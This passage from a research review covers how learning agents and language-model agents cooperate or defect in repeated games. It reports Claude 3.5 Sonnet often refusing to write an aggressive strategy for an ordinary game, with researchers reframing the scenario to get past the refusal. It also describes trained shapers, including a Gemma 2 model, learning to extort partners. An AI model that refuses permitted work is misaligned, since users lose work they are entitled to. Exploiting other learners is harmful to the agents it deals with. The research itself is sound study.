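| M-FOS against a naive learner | −0.51 and −2.14 | About −0.48 and −2.17 |
| SHAPER | At least 3.15 | 2.97 |
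| COALA-PG extorting naive learners | At least 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 |
| COALA-PG in a mixed pool | At least 0.5 of the result recovered | 0.035 |
| LOQA | At least 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with those in the released code |
| Advantage Alignment | The reported strategy, in 6 seeds | 0 of 6 |

Lee and colleagues excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment from the tournament after failing to reproduce either method's results. These failures don't show that the methods cannot work. Advantage Alignment has no released code for its prisoner's dilemma experiment, and its paper does not give the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it on LOQA's code and tried two payoff tables. Until someone reproduces the results, there is little reason to rely on the cooperation reported for either method in this game.

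The COALA-PG failure matters more for the theory, because the mixed pool is where Meulemans and colleagues found cooperation among agents learning from sampled play. Their code is not public either, and Lee and colleagues worked from a reconstruction. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation from a mixed pool with a different design, but several people worked on both papers, so this does not independently confirm the result.

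### Shaping as a means of exploitation

Whether shaping helps the partner depends on the shaper. The last column of the table shows the payoff the naive learner would get from mutual defection.

| Shaper | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Language model shaper | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |

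LOLA left its naive partner better off than a second naive learner would have. The other three left their partners with less than the payoff from mutual defection, which a player can always get at least by defecting in every round. An ordinary extortioner cannot push a partner below that payoff once the partner has settled on its best reply, but these shapers could because they kept changing strategy and their partners' learning lagged behind. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes, in a case study of M-FOS, how M-FOS alternates between extortion and outright defection once the naive learner cooperates consistently, and the learner's behaviour swings back and forth.

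The last row comes from Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), who showed in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that language models can learn to do this. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters. One copy updated after every 20-round match, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five matches and saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. The shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection with 1.00 each. The shaper did about as well against partners that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving one ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce the effect, so the longer training horizon was necessary.

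The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally cut back further. The partner kept cooperating even though it got almost nothing in return, possibly because by then it hardly ever tried defecting, much like a Q-learner whose estimate for an unused action is out of date.

When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, the shaper led its partner to mutual cooperation instead, and the partner earned 2.86. But a shaper rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs cooperated while its partner defected. The experiments cover one small model and single-word moves, and agents that can negotiate or make promises might behave differently. Still, they show that an agent that keeps learning from its interactions can lose heavily to a partner with no access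 to its weights.

Learners can defend against extortion, but each defence has a drawback. Lu and colleagues note that a learner aware that its partner can change could punish extortion instead of submitting to it, though it would lose payoff while doing so. Training DUOS against purpose-built exploiters cut the amount an opponent could take from it in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144, but made no clear difference to its tournament score in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent can also stop learning. In a long match without errors, no shaper can extort a fixed tit-for-tat player, but that player cannot adjust if its partner makes mistakes or the payoffs change.

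## What populations of language model agents do

Reinforcement learning turned one small language model into a shaper that exploited its partner. Experiments on populations of language models usually involve no such training. Experimenters take the models as released, have them play a repeated game, and make more copies of the more successful players.

### Three designs

In *move-by-move play*, the experimenter gives the model the payoffs and the match history each round, and the model names its next move. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 this way, using the letters J and F for cooperation and defection.

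With *written strategies*, the model describes a complete strategy in words, a language model translates it into code, and the code plays in the model's place. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this method because earlier tests had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent that copied them. People can also inspect the code before using it.

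In *copied setups*, each simulated user picks a model and a general instruction, such as to act selfishly, and sometimes switches to the setup of a user who earned more.

### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They collected 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompts. The Default prompt describes the game in game-theoretic terms. Under Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its Default strategy. Under Prose, the model first plans for a situation with the same structure, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and only later adapts its plan to the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

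The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds at the conventional payoffs. Each population had 12 players, each with one attitude. Before every match, a player drew a strategy at random from the 25 for its attitude. A Moran process with total payoff as fitness ran until only one attitude was left. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 500 runs for each condition. The four models and three prompts make 12 pairs, and the table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, from the lowest pair to the highest.

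| Starting population | Errors | Runs that the aggressive attitude won | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | None | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

When the attitudes started in equal numbers and there were no errors, the cooperative attitude won most often for ten of the twelve pairs, and the aggressive attitude for none. But the cooperative attitude led by more than sampling error could explain in only three of those ten. Cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate with each other in nearly every round, so which of them takes over is mostly chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default strategies, for example, each won 49% of runs.

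Errors removed much of the advantage over aggression. With errors, the aggressive attitude won most often for three pairs when all attitudes started with equal shares, and all three pairs used Gemini models. When the aggressive attitude started with a 67% majority, it finished above that share for three pairs (the paper's text counts two), but one of the three finished at 70%, which is within sampling error of 67%.

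Little of this depends on subtle skill in the models. In the same Moran process, one can replace the aggressive attitude with ALLD and the other two attitudes with tit-for-tat. The method that gives a single mutant's fixation probability also works for larger starting groups.

| Condition | ALLD against tit-for-tat, calculated | Aggressive wins, GPT-5.4 Mini, Default |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive, no errors | 1% | 2% |
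| 4 of 12 aggressive, 10% errors | 17% | 14% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, no errors | 20% | 22% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, 10% errors | 54% | 52% |

A model that wrote down only the two most famous strategies for the game would therefore have produced nearly the same results.

The Refine prompt had a larger effect. In runs that began with an aggressive majority and had no errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies won 12% of the time under Default and 59% under Refine. They earned an average of 2.43 a round against one another under Refine, compared with 1.00 under Default, so the refined strategies must have cooperated much of the time. A population can therefore do well even when the "aggressive" attitude wins, so win rates should be read alongside payoffs.

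In the May study, each provider's own model translated its strategies into code, so a difference between providers could partly reflect coding skill. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate the strategies of four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. From an even start without errors, the aggressive attitude won 1–23% of runs. From an aggressive majority with errors, it won 55–80% and finished above its starting share for six of the twelve pairs.

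The cooperative attitude won most often for six pairs. When DeepSeek V4 translated a random tenth of the strategies instead, that count rose to nine, because five near-ties between cooperative and neutral changed order. The aggressive attitude's share of wins changed by at most four points, so it is a sounder basis for comparing models than the number of pairs that favour cooperation.

### Users who copy successful setups

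*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bleaker result for a population of 512 simulated users. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two instructions, Collective or Selfish. Each model had written 512 strategies in advance for each instruction and game. In each generation, users played 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and copied that user's model and instruction with a probability that rose with the payoff gap. Rare mutations kept every combination of model and instruction available. The study ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

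The games were group social dilemmas. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or puts it into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone gets two units if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who does not contribute also keeps one unit. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but heavy harvesting can exhaust it. In the table, welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

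| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The experiments with 12 players used a different group size, game and copying rule, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The evidence is best for group size, because the simulations with 4 and 64 players used the same games and the same rule. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/n of a unit in a group of n, for a net loss of 0.5 units in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64. Large groups also keep cooperators from benefiting one another. If half the users are Collective and groups form at random, the other three members of a group of 4 are all Collective one time in eight,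 but the other 63 members of a group of 64 almost never are.

The game probably matters too. In a two-player match, a player can retaliate against a partner who defected. In these group games, players see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so withholding cooperation hurts the whole group. Even in groups of four, Selfish users ended up in the majority in two of the three games.

The copying rule looks like the least likely cause. In a population of 12 without mutation, chance decides many runs and the starting mix matters a great deal. Among 512 users over 2,000 generations, small payoff advantages have time to add up. The larger population and longer run should help reciprocity from an even start, because in a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma without errors, tit-for-tat has the advantage over ALLD once its share passes 1 in 1,997. With 10% errors, it needs about 12%. Willis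 and colleagues also varied the strength of imitation, which changed their numbers, but larger groups still carried the greater risk of poor outcomes. Running the written prisoner's dilemma strategies among 512 imitating users would directly test whether the copying rule is the cause.

### Differences between providers and generations

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose each move in tournaments with ten hand-coded strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had 24 players and five phases, and after each phase the strategies with higher scores gained players. The prompt gave the conventional payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

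| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Grim trigger can support cooperation at these payoffs only if δ is at least 1/2, so Gemini's switch to defection at δ = 0.25 fits the theory. Gemini grew from 2 players to 16 in that tournament, while GPT-4o mini had been eliminated by the third phase. In another tournament, with few hand-coded opponents, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 96% of the time and was the most forgiving of the three models, yet it finished with five players while GPT-4o mini finished with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in final numbers are weak evidence, but the gap at δ = 0.25 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

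*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Most matches lasted ten rounds, and the players knew the length. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It rose across model generations at one company and fell at another.

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
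|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

These six models faced the same set of opponents, so the comparison is fair. Comparisons between cheap and expensive models are less fair because their opponents differed. Affonso's 16 cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the nine most capable models played only fixed strategies, with a single trial for each pairing. The gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models (about 40%) and its larger ones (69–72%) may therefore partly reflect their different opponents.

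The models also differed in how much their cooperation depended on their opponent's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, a reciprocity of about 0.88, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano's reciprocity was about 0.01. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation, which rewards opponents for defecting. These results weaken the original reason for having models write strategies in advance, since several recent models clearly respond to their opponent's last move.

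In the tenth and last round, where nobody can retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to round nine and never in round ten. It evidently took account of the known length of the game, whereas Weis and colleagues had argued that their small networks did not.

Zúñiga Bolívar found that a model's provider was the strongest correlate of which attitude won, but provider rankings change from study to study. Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models more cooperative than Google's in every tournament that included both. In Affonso's study, however, the newest Gemini models cooperated far more than the small GPT-5 models. In the May study, under the Default prompt and from an even start, the two Gemini models differed more from each other than Gemini 2.5 Flash did from GPT-5.4 Mini.

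*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) also ranks models. In its experiments, 12 agents played a donation game in which no agent met the same partner twice, so cooperation had to depend on reputation. After each generation the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

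The newest models in these comparisons include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, and cooperation changed so much between earlier generations that these figures are a poor guide to how the newer ones behave.

### Familiarity with the game

Language models are trained on text that includes decades of writing on the prisoner's dilemma, including accounts of Axelrod's well-known tournaments. A model may therefore cooperate because of what it learned about the game in training rather than because of the payoffs it is given. Willis and colleagues reported in 2025 that models seemed to recognise the dilemma even under the Prose prompt and drew on familiar game-theoretic strategies.

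Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised material was of limited use in their tournaments because match lengths were uncertain and opponents were unfamiliar. They also analysed the models' written reasons, which often mentioned the time horizon or the opponent's likely strategy. But their prompt used the conventional payoffs and the letters C and D, and the advice to defect when a match will probably end soon appears in textbooks. Changing the wording and the payoffs is a more direct test of whether the models rely on memorised material.

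Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made such changes step by step in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026). Four open models each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, answering with only a move, without reasoning. The table shows average cooperation rates, with the range across games in the last row.

| Wording | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
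|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, moves Cooperate and Defect | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, moves Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, moves Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Six dilemmas with random payoffs, moves Circle and Square | 0–95% | 7–39% | 4–11% | 0–1% |

The three larger models were responding mainly to the word "Cooperate". With the conventional payoffs, the smallest model defected almost every time when the prompt named the game but only about half the time when it did not, so its apparently rational play was also partly a response to wording. In the six unnamed dilemmas with random payoffs, it almost always defected in four and cooperated 95% of the time in another. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a shift towards cooperation in this model's late layers when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but not when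 they were called Circle and Square. When asked to reason first, Llama-3-70B went from full cooperation to almost none.

In mixed pairs, the larger models stopped cooperating with a partner that defected. Every pair that included Llama-3-8B ended close to mutual defection when the models answered directly, while pairs of larger models cooperated throughout. Cooperation in a population can therefore break down when a single model of another kind joins.

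Neutral move names do not always lower cooperation. Gao and Raffo called the moves blue and yellow in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), and three of their five small open models cooperated more than 87% of the time. People in the comparison data cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. The prompt always listed blue, the cooperative move, first, so a habit of picking the first option could look like cooperation. Affonso guarded against this by randomising the letters and their order.

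*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a test that multiplies every payoff by the same number. This does not change any equilibrium or any threshold for δ, so a player responding only to the strategic structure should behave the same way.

The wording of the rest of the prompt can matter as much as the names of the moves. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of identical models the same persona, written in different formats, and had them play ten rounds at the conventional payoffs. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23% with a descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Varying the description of the game changed cooperation by at most 19 points.

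Changing the format of one paragraph in the prompt shifted the cooperation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by more than the 70-point gap between Affonso's least and most cooperative models. The change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. The Claude and Gemini models were also more sensitive to the format when they played copies of themselves, while DeepSeek was less sensitive. A ranking of models from a single prompt may therefore largely reflect how they respond to that prompt.

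### Selection among fixed models

No model in these populations learns from payoffs the way a Q-learner or a gradient learner does. The Moran process and the imitating users change how many players use each model or attitude, but not the models' weights. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, successful agents influence new ones only through text in the prompt. The large changes between generations of a developer's models do come from training, but nothing in these experiments links that training to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

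Selection of this kind can spread only strategies that the models already produce. If no model writes a strategy that recovers well from errors, copying will not create one, although a new prompt might. Training can change the strategies a model produces, as with the sequence models that Weis and colleagues trained against each other. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on a freshly sampled payoff matrix at every step, so that it could not memorise the answers. The trained models' play barely changed when the researchers reordered the moves or rescaled the payoffs, and it carried over to games of other sizes. These experiments used single matrix games, so they do not show what a population of such models would do in the repeated dilemma.
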